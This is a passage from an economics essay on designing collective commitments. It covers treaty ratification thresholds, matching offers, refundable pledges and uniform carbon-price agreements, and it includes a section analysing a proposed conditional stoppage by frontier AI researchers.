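The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for developed countries, also had thresholds for both the number of parties and their share of emissions. Under Article 25, it could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The group included Russia and the formerly communist countries of eastern Europe.

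At first, no single country could block the treaty. Blocking it would have taken more than 45 per cent of the group's emissions, and the United States, the largest emitter, had 36.1 per cent. But in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the treaty, and Australia, with 2.1 per cent, refused to ratify it the next year. The remaining countries had 61.8 per cent between them, so any country with more than 6.8 per cent could now block the treaty. Japan had 8.5 per cent and Russia had 17.4 per cent. Japan and the European Union ratified in 2002, which left the decision to Russia.

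Russia used its position to win concessions. In November 2001, at a conference in Marrakesh, the other parties agreed to raise the credit that Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin responded that the EU had met Russia halfway and that Russia would speed up its ratification. Russia deposited its ratification that November, and the Kyoto Protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

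It is hard to say how much of this was in exchange for Russia's signature. The EU had commercial reasons to want Russia in the World Trade Organization, and Russia already expected to earn money from the treaty. Its limit was set at its 1990 emissions level, and its emissions had since fallen steeply with the collapse of Soviet industry, so it would have spare allowances to sell. But the order of events fits a party that knew it was pivotal. The other parties also got little in return, because Russia could meet its limit without cutting emissions. Being pivotal gave Russia a reason to join and the power to bargain over the terms, but it did not increase Russia's contribution.

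The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept both numbers but changed what they measured. Article 21 required 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so even together they could not have blocked the agreement. They joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than a year after its adoption.

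Paris was also easier to ratify because it obliges countries to submit climate pledges but lets them decide the content. Governments had so little to lose by joining that few needed the assurance a threshold gives. The speed with which Paris took effect is therefore weak evidence that thresholds work. Kyoto is the better test because it imposed real limits on some of its members, and it took much longer to enter into force.

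### The test ban and the Doha Amendment

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the most demanding participation clause. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in it have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list was a way to include India, Israel and Pakistan, because some nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while those three could still test.

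The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only if 44 named states ratify it. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, citing the American failure to ratify, which raised the number of missing required ratifications to nine.

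In the ten-party example, a threshold of ten made every party pivotal, and each joined because it gained 6 by doing so. The test ban's clause gives the same veto to states that may prefer to keep the option of testing, and for such states being pivotal is a reason to refuse. India objected to its inclusion in the list during the negotiations and announced that it would not sign.

Because nine required states have not ratified the treaty, it would still bind nobody if the United States ratified tomorrow. Each of the nine can truthfully say that its own ratification would not bring the treaty into force, so the clause puts hardly any pressure on those that might be persuaded. The restraint that exists on testing depends on informal moratoria.

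The Doha Amendment failed in a different way. It extended the Kyoto Protocol with new emission limits for 2013 to 2020. Like any amendment to the Protocol, it needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192. The parties adopted it in December 2012, but the 144th acceptance didn't arrive until 2 October 2020. The amendment took effect 90 days later, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

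Fewer than 40 countries had limits under the amendment, so most of the 144 acceptances had to come from countries with no limits to meet. Accepting was easy for them but unimportant, so free-riding does not explain the delay. The amendment could take effect without 48 of the parties, and until the very end no government had much reason to think that its own acceptance mattered.

The delay did little damage. The European Union, which had accepted the largest share of the obligations, wrote its emissions limit into its own law and met it without waiting for the threshold to be reached. That is reassuring for climate policy, but it also means that the threshold had little to do with the result, since the EU was in effect keeping an unconditional commitment.

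### Counting, naming and leaving

These cases suggest that a threshold should measure whatever makes other countries' participation valuable. Under the high seas treaty's simple count, Palau's ratification mattered as much as China's would have. Such a count can bring a treaty into force without the countries that matter most, or delay it because countries that hardly matter have not ratified, as happened with Doha. A threshold based on share of emissions or consumption avoids both problems.

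A weighted threshold also requires a statistic that all parties accept and a date for measuring it, and the choice of date can have large effects. Kyoto's clause gave Russia 17.4 per cent of the emissions counted because it used figures from 1990. By 2004 Russia emitted far less, but its power to block the treaty still depended on its Soviet-era emissions.

The most direct approach is to name the states whose ratification is essential, but the test ban treaty shows the danger of naming too many. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required ratification by only three named states, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, plus any 40 others. It took effect in 1970, although the other two nuclear powers, France and China, did not join until 1992. The drafters had accepted a treaty without those two so that neither could block it. Anyone drafting an AI treaty has to make the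 same choice about the few states with leading AI developers.

A treaty that must be ratified by a long list of states can still take effect when those states share an interest. McEvoy and colleagues note that the convention protecting the north-east Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties to ratify it. It took effect in 1998, six years after it was adopted.

A participation threshold usually applies only to a treaty's entry into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below the number required for it to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Kyoto Protocol stayed in force after Canada left in 2012, as did the Paris Agreement after the United States left in 2020 and again in January 2026.

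In the ten-party example, the option to leave undoes much of what the threshold of ten achieved. All ten ratify because each is pivotal, and each gains 6. If one then leaves, it gets 9, because the other nine must still contribute. Notice periods only delay this. A trade ban like Montreal's prevents it, because the ban applies to parties that leave as well as those that never joined, so leaving brings 0 instead of 9.

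A treaty can also require a minimum number of parties to stay in force. The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and Article XV ends it if withdrawals leave fewer than 16 parties. If a treaty among ten parties set this minimum at ten, it would continue to depend on each of them, but a single departure, for any reason, would release all the others.

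## Matching offers, rebates and refundable pledges

In a matching offer, one party promises to add *m* units for each unit that others give, where *m* is the matching rate. The amount it owes is therefore proportional to what they give, whereas a commitment with a participation threshold is all or nothing.

Matching lowers the price of the public good for whoever gives first. In the ten-party example, where contributing one unit costs 4 and brings the contributor 1, a party breaks even if the other nine together add 3 units for each unit it gives, because its 4 then buys four units, each worth 1 to it. The nine can do this by each promising a third of a unit. They also gain, since each spends 4/3 and receives 4.

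Suppose all ten parties promise to match at one-third, and each then gives a quarter of a unit directly. Each also owes a third of the nine quarters the others gave, or three-quarters of a unit, so everyone contributes one full unit and gains 6. If any party withdraws its offer, the others receive only 8/3 units of matching for each unit they give. They then lose 1/3 on each unit and stop giving, so every party is pivotal.

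The arrangement is fragile, because at a rate of exactly one-third nobody gains by giving first. At a rate of 0.4, a party that gives first gains 0.6 per unit. But one party can then free ride by withdrawing its offer, because the others will still gain 0.2 per unit by giving.

### Bidding up the rates

Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, showed how parties might arrive at suitable matching rates without coercion. They first announce their rates and then, knowing everyone's, decide how much to give. For identical parties with perfect information, his model predicts the efficient amount of the public good.

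In *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006) consider two countries, Rome and Greece, with matching rates *m* and μ. Rome can add one unit to total contributions in two ways. If it gives directly, Greece's matching covers part of the unit and Rome pays 1/(1 + μ). If Greece gives and Rome matches, Rome pays *m*/(1 + *m*). With both rates at 0.5, giving directly costs Rome 0.67 and matching costs it 0.33. Each country therefore prefers matching to giving directly, and raises its rate to get the other to give more.

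The bidding stops when *m*μ = 1, for example at rates of 1 and 1, or 2 and 0.5, because the two ways of adding a unit then cost the same. At these rates, the two countries' prices for a unit given directly add up to 1, its full cost. Each country gives until one more unit is worth no more to it than its price. The last unit's combined value to the two countries therefore equals its full cost, which is economists' condition for the right amount of a public good.

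All this assumes that both countries keep their promises. Boadway and colleagues also consider what happens if only Rome can bind itself. The table applies their formulas to two countries that each have 100 to spend and care equally about the public good and their own consumption. (Each maximises ln *G* + ln *x*, where *G* is the total given and *x* is what the country keeps.)

| | Rome gives | Greece gives | Total |
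|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| Both promise to match | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only Rome promises to match | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Rome commits to a fixed amount | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Rome promises a fixed amount if Greece gives enough | 25 | 75 | 100 |

When only Rome can promise to match, Greece ends up worse off than with no promises, because it gives 17 more while the total rises by only 8. Rome does better than it would if both countries matched. If Rome can only commit to a fixed amount, its best choice is to give nothing, because Greece would give less in response to anything Rome gave.

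In the last row, Rome promises 25 if Greece gives at least 75, and nothing otherwise. The total is efficient, but Rome takes the whole gain, since Greece does no better than if it had provided the good alone. Greece must also believe that Rome would otherwise give nothing. If Greece gave only 50, Rome would still want to add 25. If Greece expects that, Rome has to offer better terms. A conditional promise can produce the efficient total, but the split of the gain depends on who is able to make the promise.

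Parties can also pay each other to contribute. The economist Hal Varian published a general scheme of this kind, the compensation mechanism, in 1994. In one example, a factory pollutes a fishery, and both firms know the damage but the regulator does not. The fishery names a tax that the factory must pay on each unit of output, and the factory names the compensation that the fishery receives per unit. The factory also pays a penalty if the two figures differ, so it tries to match the fishery's figure. If the compensation exceeds the true damage, the fishery profits from extra output and names a lower tax to encourage it. If the compensation is too small, the fishery names a higher tax. The figures stop changing only when both equal the true damage.

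This version needs a regulator to move the money, but in simple dilemmas the parties can make the payments themselves. Suppose contributing costs a party 4 and brings 3 to each of two parties. Each loses 1 by contributing, so either can persuade the other to contribute by paying it 1, and receives 3 in return. Jang and colleagues cite several laboratory games of this type in which people invested more than they would have without the payments.

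Agreements to share costs have the same problem as generous matching rates. In an example from Jang and colleagues, each of four players can invest 10 to give every player 9, and those who sign the agreement split the cost of one another's investments. Two signatories are enough to make investing worthwhile for both. If all four sign and invest, each ends with 26, but a player who refuses to sign ends with 27 because the other three still invest.

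Jang and colleagues then suppose that players like to return kindness, and find that the best agreement may be one that nobody signs. In their equilibrium, everyone invests informally, but a single signature would stop all investment. By not signing, a player spares each of the others a loss of 26, which they regard as much kinder than an ordinary investment worth 9 to them. Players then need only about a third as much concern for reciprocity to sustain full investment. It is hard to see how real negotiators would come to treat a signature as a signal to stop investing, though Jang and colleagues suggest that an informal agreement could create this expectation.

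### Countries that match each other's cuts

Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2009), in *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit*, apply the two-stage logic to emissions. Each country announces how much it will cut for every tonne others cut, and then all countries choose their own cuts. They conclude that this leads to the efficient total of emissions for any number of countries. If the countries can trade emission quotas afterwards, an extra tonne of emissions also becomes equally valuable everywhere, so no country makes an expensive cut while another passes up a cheap one.

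In *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020) found problems with this argument. It takes the countries' initial emissions as given, and its results require at least one country to be emitting so much that it would gain by cutting even without an agreement. The proofs also fail in the general case, and Molina and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for more than two countries.

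Their own model has two countries, which may differ in wealth and in how much climate change harms them. Each benefits from its own emissions and suffers damage from the total. Each starts from the emissions it would choose in its own interest, so neither has a reason to cut alone. Country *i*'s total cut is *Aᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *mᵢaⱼ*, where *aᵢ* is its unconditional cut and *mᵢ* is the rate at which it matches country *j*'s unconditional cut, *aⱼ*. As with Rome and Greece, the countries settle on matching rates that multiply to 1.

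Suppose the first country offers to cut half a tonne for each tonne the second cuts, and the second offers two tonnes for one. If the first starts by cutting 10 million tonnes, the second cuts 20 million, and the same cuts result if the second starts with 20 million. Molina and colleagues prove that both countries emit less and are better off than without the agreement, and that no small change in their cuts could benefit both. The cuts don't generally maximise the two countries' combined welfare, because one may still be giving up more valuable emissions than the other.

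Molina and colleagues call the model a "proof-of-concept", and it leaves out much of what makes climate agreements difficult. Countries set a century of policy in a single decision and cannot react to what the others later do. The model also assumes that they keep their promises. If only one country could abandon its matching rate, it would have no reason to, since the other would respond by making smaller unconditional cuts. If both could, the announcements would have no effect and emissions would return to their starting level.

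A two-country agreement would not be enough in practice either, since even China and the United States together produce only about 45 per cent of global emissions. When members cut, outsiders have a reason to emit more, so Molina and colleagues think every country would probably have to sign. Members must also promise not to exceed the emissions they would have had without the agreement. Nobody can observe that level once the agreement exists, so a country can exaggerate it and pass off ordinary emissions as a cut.

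Matching has worked fairly well in laboratory experiments. Guttman's experiments, reported in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, supported his theory over the conventional one. Molina and colleagues note that these experiments used groups of three to six, and that a later study by Bracht and colleagues also found large improvements with pairs of participants.

### What donors do with a match

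These models assume that people give more as the price of giving falls. Fundraisers assume this too, and often advertise matches of two or three dollars for each dollar given. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested this on 50,083 past donors to a liberal American civil-liberties organisation. In August 2005 the organisation sent them a four-page letter about Supreme Court nominations. Karlan and List randomly chose two-thirds of the letters to include an offer from a fellow member to match each gift at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1, up to a maximum.

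| | No match | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the donor of $1 for the charity | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.33 | $0.25 |
| Share of recipients who gave | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Donations per letter, without the match | $0.81 | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.94 |

Across the three rates, the match raised donations per letter by 19 per cent. More people gave, but the average gift did not grow. Raising the rate from 1:1 to 3:1 halved the price of giving again but had no detectable effect. The maximum size of the match, which ranged from $25,000 to $100,000, had no detectable effect either.

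This result would be very odd if donors were responding to price. Karlan and List suggest other reasons why a match might work. People may take it as a sign that someone with money trusts the charity, or that their own gift is needed now. Some donors may also care about having given rather than how much the charity receives. The match raised donations per letter by 55 per cent in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but had no effect in states that had voted for John Kerry.

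Later experiments make the case for matching look weaker. Karlan, List and Shafir (2011), in *Small Matches and Charitable Giving*, wrote to nearly 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that matches worked. Active donors tended to give more, but lapsed ones did not respond or gave less. Huck and Rasul (2011), in *Matched Fundraising*, wrote to visitors to the Bavarian State Opera and found that announcing an outright gift raised donations more than offering a match. The average donation was about €74 when the letter mentioned no large donor, and €132 when it announced that one had given €60,000. When the letter said that the donor would instead match gifts, the average was €101 at a rate of 50 per cent and €92 at 100 per cent.

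A match can depend on how many people give. In *Contingent Match Incentives Increase Donations* (2014), Anik, Norton and Ariely told donors that a match would take effect only if a certain share of others gave. The most people committed to regular donations when the required share was 75 per cent. They explain that donors take this level as a sign that most people will probably give, but still see it as achievable.

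A rebate can lower the price of giving by as much as a match. Under a 1:1 match, a donor gives $10 and the charity receives $20. Under a 50 per cent rebate, a donor gives the charity $20 and gets $10 back. The donor spends $10 and the charity receives $20 in both cases, so a calculating donor would treat the two offers alike. But in laboratory experiments that Eckel and Grossman published in 2003, charities received more under the match. One likely reason is that people decide on a sum to give and don't fully adjust it to the terms. If a donor has settled on giving $10, the charity receives $20 under the match and only $10 under the rebate.

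This evidence comes from small gifts by individuals, who have little reason to work out the exact price of giving. A finance ministry would probably be more careful, but the experiments still offer little reason to think that a government or company could get others to contribute much more just by raising its matching rate.

### Money back if too few join

Some public goods are useless unless fully paid for. Suppose the ten parties want a lighthouse that costs 40 and is worth 10 to each of them. If they pay in advance and the total falls short, they lose their money. A refundable pledge, also called an assurance contract, removes that risk because it is returned or cancelled if the total misses the target. The crowdfunding website Kickstarter, for example, charges backers only if a project reaches its goal.

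If the other nine parties have pledged 36, the tenth is pivotal and gains 6 by pledging the last 4. But the guarantee does not make anyone pledge, so the project can fail even though all ten want it, as with a treaty threshold. And if the other nine pledge the full 40, the tenth gains 10 without paying anything.

Boadway and colleagues (2006) describe a theory by Bagnoli and Lipman in which pledges add up to exactly the cost in an important group of equilibria, and note that two later laboratory studies supported it.

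Pledges seldom add up to the exact cost, so the organiser needs a rule for any excess. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, compared three. If the parties pledge 50 for a lighthouse that costs 40, the organiser can keep the extra 10, return a fifth of each pledge, or spend the 10 on something useful to everyone, such as a brighter lamp. People contributed most under the third rule. The brighter lamp gives them something for the extra money, whereas returning it, though it seems fairest, only protects them from overpaying.

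In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a way to stop everyone from waiting. If too few people sign, the organiser pays a bonus to those who did. Suppose the lighthouse needs all ten parties to pay 4 each, and the bonus is 1.

| Payoff to the tenth party | Fewer than nine others sign | All nine others sign |
|---|---|---|
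| Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Signs an ordinary refundable pledge | 0 | 6 |
| Signs a pledge with a bonus | 1 | 6 |

With the bonus, each party does better by signing, whatever the others do, so everyone signs and the organiser never pays the bonus. The organiser could charge each party 5 instead of 4 and keep the 10 left over, and each party would still gain 5.

The result is weaker if the project doesn't need everyone. If eight parties at 5 each are enough, the bonus still rules out failure, because any party that expects a shortfall will want to sign. But two parties can stay out and use the lighthouse for free. A bonus can also attract parties that don't want the lighthouse. They may sign in the hope of being paid when the project fails, and would then have a reason to help it fail.

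Refund bonuses have nevertheless worked well in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* that bonuses could raise the share of successful campaigns by 50 per cent or more. Paying only those who had pledged early worked as well as paying everyone, and cost less.

### A conditional stoppage by AI researchers

A proposal posted on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies a refundable pledge to labour instead of money. Researchers at frontier developers would each promise to stop working on more capable AI for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier developer signed too. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The companies provisionally listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta,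 xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. N and K would be set after a survey of what researchers would accept.

A website would collect the pledges. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would publish the names only if the condition was met. Until then, it would show a running count for each company, with the companies labelled by letter. Signatories could revoke their pledges at any time and would have to if they changed jobs.

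The pledge addresses a collective action problem. A researcher who stops alone may lose their job without slowing the work, since a colleague can take over. If only one company's staff stop, that company falls behind its rivals. Under the pledge, nobody stops unless people at all the companies do, and if too few sign, employers never have to find out who did.

Requiring N signatures at every company protects each company from losing ground, but it also lets the least willing workforce block the whole commitment. If N were 100 and six companies had 300 signatories each, 99 at the seventh would be too few and nobody would stop. The seventh might well be Chinese, since according to the proposal, researchers in China would probably face more government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the condition easier to meet, but some Western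 researchers might then refuse to sign. A fixed N also requires a much larger share of the staff at a small company than at a large one.

Secrecy only postpones retaliation, because the names become public when the stoppage begins, which is when employers have most reason to act on them. Researchers would have some protection in numbers, since dismissing hundreds at once would hurt a company more than dismissing one. But those on H-1B visas, a common American work permit, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs, and K months could easily be longer than that.

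A refund protects donors from paying for a project that fails, but these researchers would face their main costs if the pledge succeeds. A bonus like Tabarrok's, which is paid when a pledge fails, would therefore not cover those costs. A fund for lost wages and legal fees during the stoppage would help more, and the proposal includes a question about what support would make taking part realistic.

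Verification is harder still, because it conflicts with anonymity. The site must confirm that each signatory works at a given company without alerting the employer, and according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. The signatories cannot see the names behind the count, so before risking their jobs they would have to trust the operator that 100 pledges came from 100 real researchers. Once the stoppage began, somebody would also have to judge whether those still working were doing only safety research. A signatory who carried on as before would face no penalty except embarrassment.

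Even a stoppage that everyone honoured might slow AI development less than its organisers hoped. One commenter on the proposal objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposer replied that companies still need their researchers, but that a walkout may soon no longer have a major effect. According to an open letter by AI company employees from July 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company loses less from a walkout when AI does more of the work.

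The proposal argues that the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A large count would show that many researchers were prepared to make a personal sacrifice, which is stronger evidence of concern than signatures on an ordinary open letter. The proposal also suggests that a small count would show that researchers are reluctant to act, and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. This second inference is doubtful. The count might be small because researchers feared for their visas, distrusted the website, or thought that N was out of reach, and readers could not tell from the count whether these were the reasons or whether researchers were unconcerned about AI.

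## A common commitment on a single measure

A matching offer needs a unit that both sides accept. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the European Union pledged to cut its emissions by 40 per cent, and the United States pledged 26 to 28 per cent. But according to Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020), the EU measured its cut from 1990 and the United States from 2005, so the percentages alone don't show who promised more.

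In a 2015 article in *Nature*, the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued that climate promises stay small because countries make them separately, without a common measure. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) reprints the article and builds on it. The book's central claim is that people cooperate on the principle "I will if you will", and that a large group can apply this principle only through a common commitment, in which all parties together accept one obligation on one measure.

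The article illustrates this with a game. Ten players have $10 each and pledge some of it to a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a dollar in the pot returns 20 cents to the player who gave it. If each player simply contributes what they pledged, a selfish player pledges nothing. If a referee instead collects from everyone only as much as the lowest pledge, a player who pledges $10 can't end with less than $10, and ends with $20 if everyone else does the same. Pledging the full amount is therefore never worse than pledging less, although a single pledge of $0 still leaves all ten with their original $10.

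MacKay and his co-authors compare a common commitment to a speed limit. If drivers each chose their own limit, they would drive as fast as they liked, and the police would have nothing useful to enforce. Drivers accept a common limit below the speed most of them would choose because it slows everyone else too.

### One price or many quantities

The Kyoto negotiators first looked for a common commitment on quantities. They considered at least ten formulas for dividing up the cuts and could not agree on any. Each country then submitted its own number, and these ranged from a cut of 8 per cent to an increase of 10 per cent. An equal percentage cut would require very different efforts from a growing economy and one that has just collapsed. An equal allowance per person would oblige rich countries to buy permits from poor ones on a scale they have refused to consider.

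Cramton and colleagues propose a common price instead. Each country would charge for its carbon emissions, and its average charge per tonne would have to be at least an agreed minimum. A government could use a tax or a cap-and-trade system, in which it limits total emissions and firms trade permits to emit. It would keep the revenue and could use it to lower other taxes.

Weitzman (2017), in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, argues that a price gives negotiators a focal point, Schelling's term for an answer that people converge on because they expect others to. The obvious price agreement is for every country to charge the same price and keep the revenue, while the obvious quantity agreement is equal permits per person, which sends large sums abroad. A treaty among *n* countries also requires agreement on either *n* separate quotas or a single price. Weitzman calls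 the claim that one price is easier to negotiate a plausible conjecture that he cannot prove. The failure of Kyoto's formulas supports it, but is only one case.

### What a country would choose for everyone

A common commitment also changes how much each country wants to do. Suppose each of ten countries gains *a* from every unit of emissions that anyone cuts, and cutting *x* units costs a country *x*²/2. The next unit then costs about *x*, so each further cut is more expensive than the last.

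A country that chooses alone maximises *a*(*x* + the others' cuts) − *x*²/2. It stops when the next unit costs as much as it brings that country, which is at *x* = *a*. If it instead chooses one level for all ten, it maximises 10*ax* − *x*²/2, because each unit it cuts now comes with nine more from the others. It therefore wants *x* = 10*a*. With *a* = 1, the results are:

| | Each country chooses alone | One level for all ten |
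|---|---|---|
| Cut by each country | 1 | 10 |
| Benefit to each from the total cut | 10 | 100 |
| Cost to each | 0.5 | 50 |
| Net gain to each | 9.5 | 50 |

The countries are just as selfish in the second column as in the first. A country that negotiates its own quota wants a lenient one, but a country that negotiates a price for everyone weighs its own cost from a high price against the cuts that price will bring about elsewhere. Weitzman calls this effect a "countervailing force". The price and the cut are interchangeable in this example, since firms that face a carbon price of 10 will cut until cutting the next unit costs 10.

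The common level stops free-riding only among the countries that accept it. If nine of the ten countries agree on a common level, they choose 9 each. The tenth, which still cuts 1 for its own benefit, then gains 81.5 instead of the 50 it would gain by joining.

Harstad (2020) partly defends separate pledges on these grounds. In his model, a fixed group of countries does worse with individual pledges than with a negotiated bargain. But individual pledges require less of each member, so more countries join, and total cuts can be larger. Kyoto's targets bound only 37 countries, while nearly every country made a pledge under Paris. In the model, a demanding agreement works better when there are few other countries to attract, or when enough will join whatever the terms. Cramton and colleagues would still need a way to bring in the countries that don't join.

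### When countries want different levels

Suppose the tenth country gains only 0.3 from each unit, while the other nine still gain 1. That country wants a common level of 3, while the others want 10. The outcome depends on the rule for choosing the level.

| | Lowest proposal binds all ten | The nine go ahead without the tenth | Majority vote binds all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common level | 3 | 9 | 10 |
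| Net gain to each of the nine | 25.5 | 40.8 | 50 |
| Net gain to the tenth | 4.5 | 24.3 | −20 |

Under the lowest-proposal rule, no country has to do more than it offered, but here the rule lets one reluctant country hold the rest to less than a third of what they want. All ten would be better off if that country stayed out. The other nine would gain the most from a majority vote, but the tenth would lose, so it would refuse to be bound by the vote.

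The efficient level in this example is 9.3, the sum of what all ten countries gain from one unit, so the vote comes close. More generally, Weitzman argues in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014) that a vote on a uniform price, with countries' votes weighted by population, gives a nearly efficient result when the median person's benefit from a further cut is close to the average. The result can also be far from efficient. If six of the ten countries gained 0.3 and four gained 1, the majority would choose 3, while the efficient level would be 5.8.

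In a later article, Weitzman imagines a "World Climate Assembly" that votes in this way. He concedes that it is a "heroic assumption" that enough nations would give up their freedom to pollute and accept the result. UN climate negotiations work by consensus, which in practice gives a small minority a veto.

Countries differ in their costs as well as their benefits. Suppose all ten gain 1 from each unit, but cutting is twice as expensive in five of them. At any given price, the five low-cost countries cut twice as much as the others. They therefore want a price of only 7.5, while the high-cost countries want 15, because a uniform price makes the low-cost countries do most of the cutting. A poor country with many old coal plants might be one of these low-cost countries. The lowest-proposal rule then produces a total cut of 56 units. If the countries negotiated an equal cut instead, the high-cost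 countries would hold everyone to 5 units each, for a total of 50.

### Three ways to negotiate

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested these ideas on 500 people in Munich. Players in groups of four could invest in a public good. In the main version, they started with different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the investments. They first chose whether to join a three-minute negotiation, and anyone who stayed out could invest any amount. The groups were reshuffled after each of five rounds.

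Some groups negotiated individual commitments, in which each participant promised their own amount, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. Others tried to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each participant, as negotiators first attempted at Kyoto. In the remaining groups, each participant proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. The table shows average investment, including by players who stayed out, as a percentage of the level that would have been best for the group.

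| | Individual commitments | Tailored agreement | Uniform minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different players, binding promises | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Different players, promises not binding | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Identical players, binding promises | 41% | 58% | 57% |

When promises were binding, 82 per cent of players joined the negotiation under the uniform minimum, about the same as under individual commitments. The uniform minimum without enforcement produced slightly more investment than the other two designs did with enforcement. But enforcement still raised investment under the uniform minimum by 31 percentage points, so a good measure does not remove the need for binding promises.

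The tailored agreements failed mainly because players could not settle on one. Only 43 per cent of those negotiations ended in agreement, although the agreements reached came to 87 per cent of the best level. Among identical players, for whom equal shares were an obvious answer, the tailored agreement did as well as the uniform one. This comparison is the best evidence for the argument about focal points, because the advantage of a single number disappeared when players had another obvious answer.

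The experiment favoured the lowest-proposal rule in one respect, because even the least keen players had reason to propose a high minimum. By Schmidt and Ockenfels's own analysis, selfish players would have reached the efficient outcome whenever at least three took part. The reluctant tenth country in the example has no such reason to propose a high minimum. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise that some of the 192 countries will always be unwilling, and that the lowest proposal could then prevent any cooperation. They suggest starting with a "climate club" of large economies, an idea of the economist William Nordhaus, and drawing in others later with financial support and charges on their exports. Players in the experiment also invested in a single currency that everyone could count, whereas governments would first have to agree on how to measure a carbon price.

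### Fairness, measurement and evasion

Poorer countries can object that a uniform price ignores who caused the problem and who can afford to solve it. Cramton and colleagues would answer with a fund that transfers money from rich countries to poor ones. In the example with one reluctant country, if each of the other nine pays it 5 to accept the majority's level of 10, the nine gain 45 each and the tenth gains 25. All ten then do better than if the nine had gone ahead without it.

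The book suggests making every payment into or out of the fund proportional to the agreed price. A poor country would then have a reason to vote for a high price, because it would receive more. But countries would still have to negotiate each one's share of the payments, and the single price was supposed to avoid negotiating many numbers. Each number would, however, be only a sum of money and not a plan for a whole economy.

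Measuring the price is awkward because governments already tax and subsidise fuel. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a price of $50 a tonne adds about 12 cents a litre. A government could introduce that charge, cut its ordinary petrol duty by 12 cents and leave drivers paying the same as before. Counting all fuel taxes and subsidies would reveal this. But an existing duty of 50 cents a litre would then count as a carbon price of more than $200 a tonne, and a country that taxes petrol heavily to pay for its roads could meet much of its obligation without taxing coal. Counting only changes since a base year avoids this problem but gives no credit to countries that taxed fuel early. Ian Parry, a tax specialist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), acknowledges the accounting problem in his chapter of the book but considers it manageable.

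A government that keeps the revenue can also return it to the firms that paid it. A subsidy for each tonne of steel gives a steelmaker less reason to cut production, even though the official carbon price has not changed. A government might also fail to collect the tax from firms it wants to protect. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, two of the book's contributors, prefer an international cap-and-trade system because they think it would be easier to monitor. Another contributor, Richard Cooper, replies that countries would negotiate caps that were too high, and that handing out permits at home would invite corruption. Both approaches need inspectors whom other countries trust.

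Many governments may not want a carbon price at all. Parry answers that a fair amount of carbon pricing is in a country's own interest, mainly because burning less coal reduces deaths from air pollution, so countries could start without waiting for others. He also prefers a common minimum price to an identical price everywhere, so that countries with dirtier air or a greater need for revenue can charge more. This is a good argument for modest prices, but it does not cover the part of the price that benefits only other countries, which needs an agreement.

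### A price on shipping emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has come close to adopting a common commitment. Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would limit how much greenhouse gas large ships' fuel may emit per unit of energy, whatever flag the ships fly. The 2025 text would have charged ships $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide for missing the looser of two targets, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026), and less for missing only the stricter one. The money would have gone into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

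This is not quite a uniform carbon price, because a ship pays nothing for emissions within its target. Small island states had asked for a flat charge on all shipping emissions, which would have been closer to what MacKay and his co-authors proposed.

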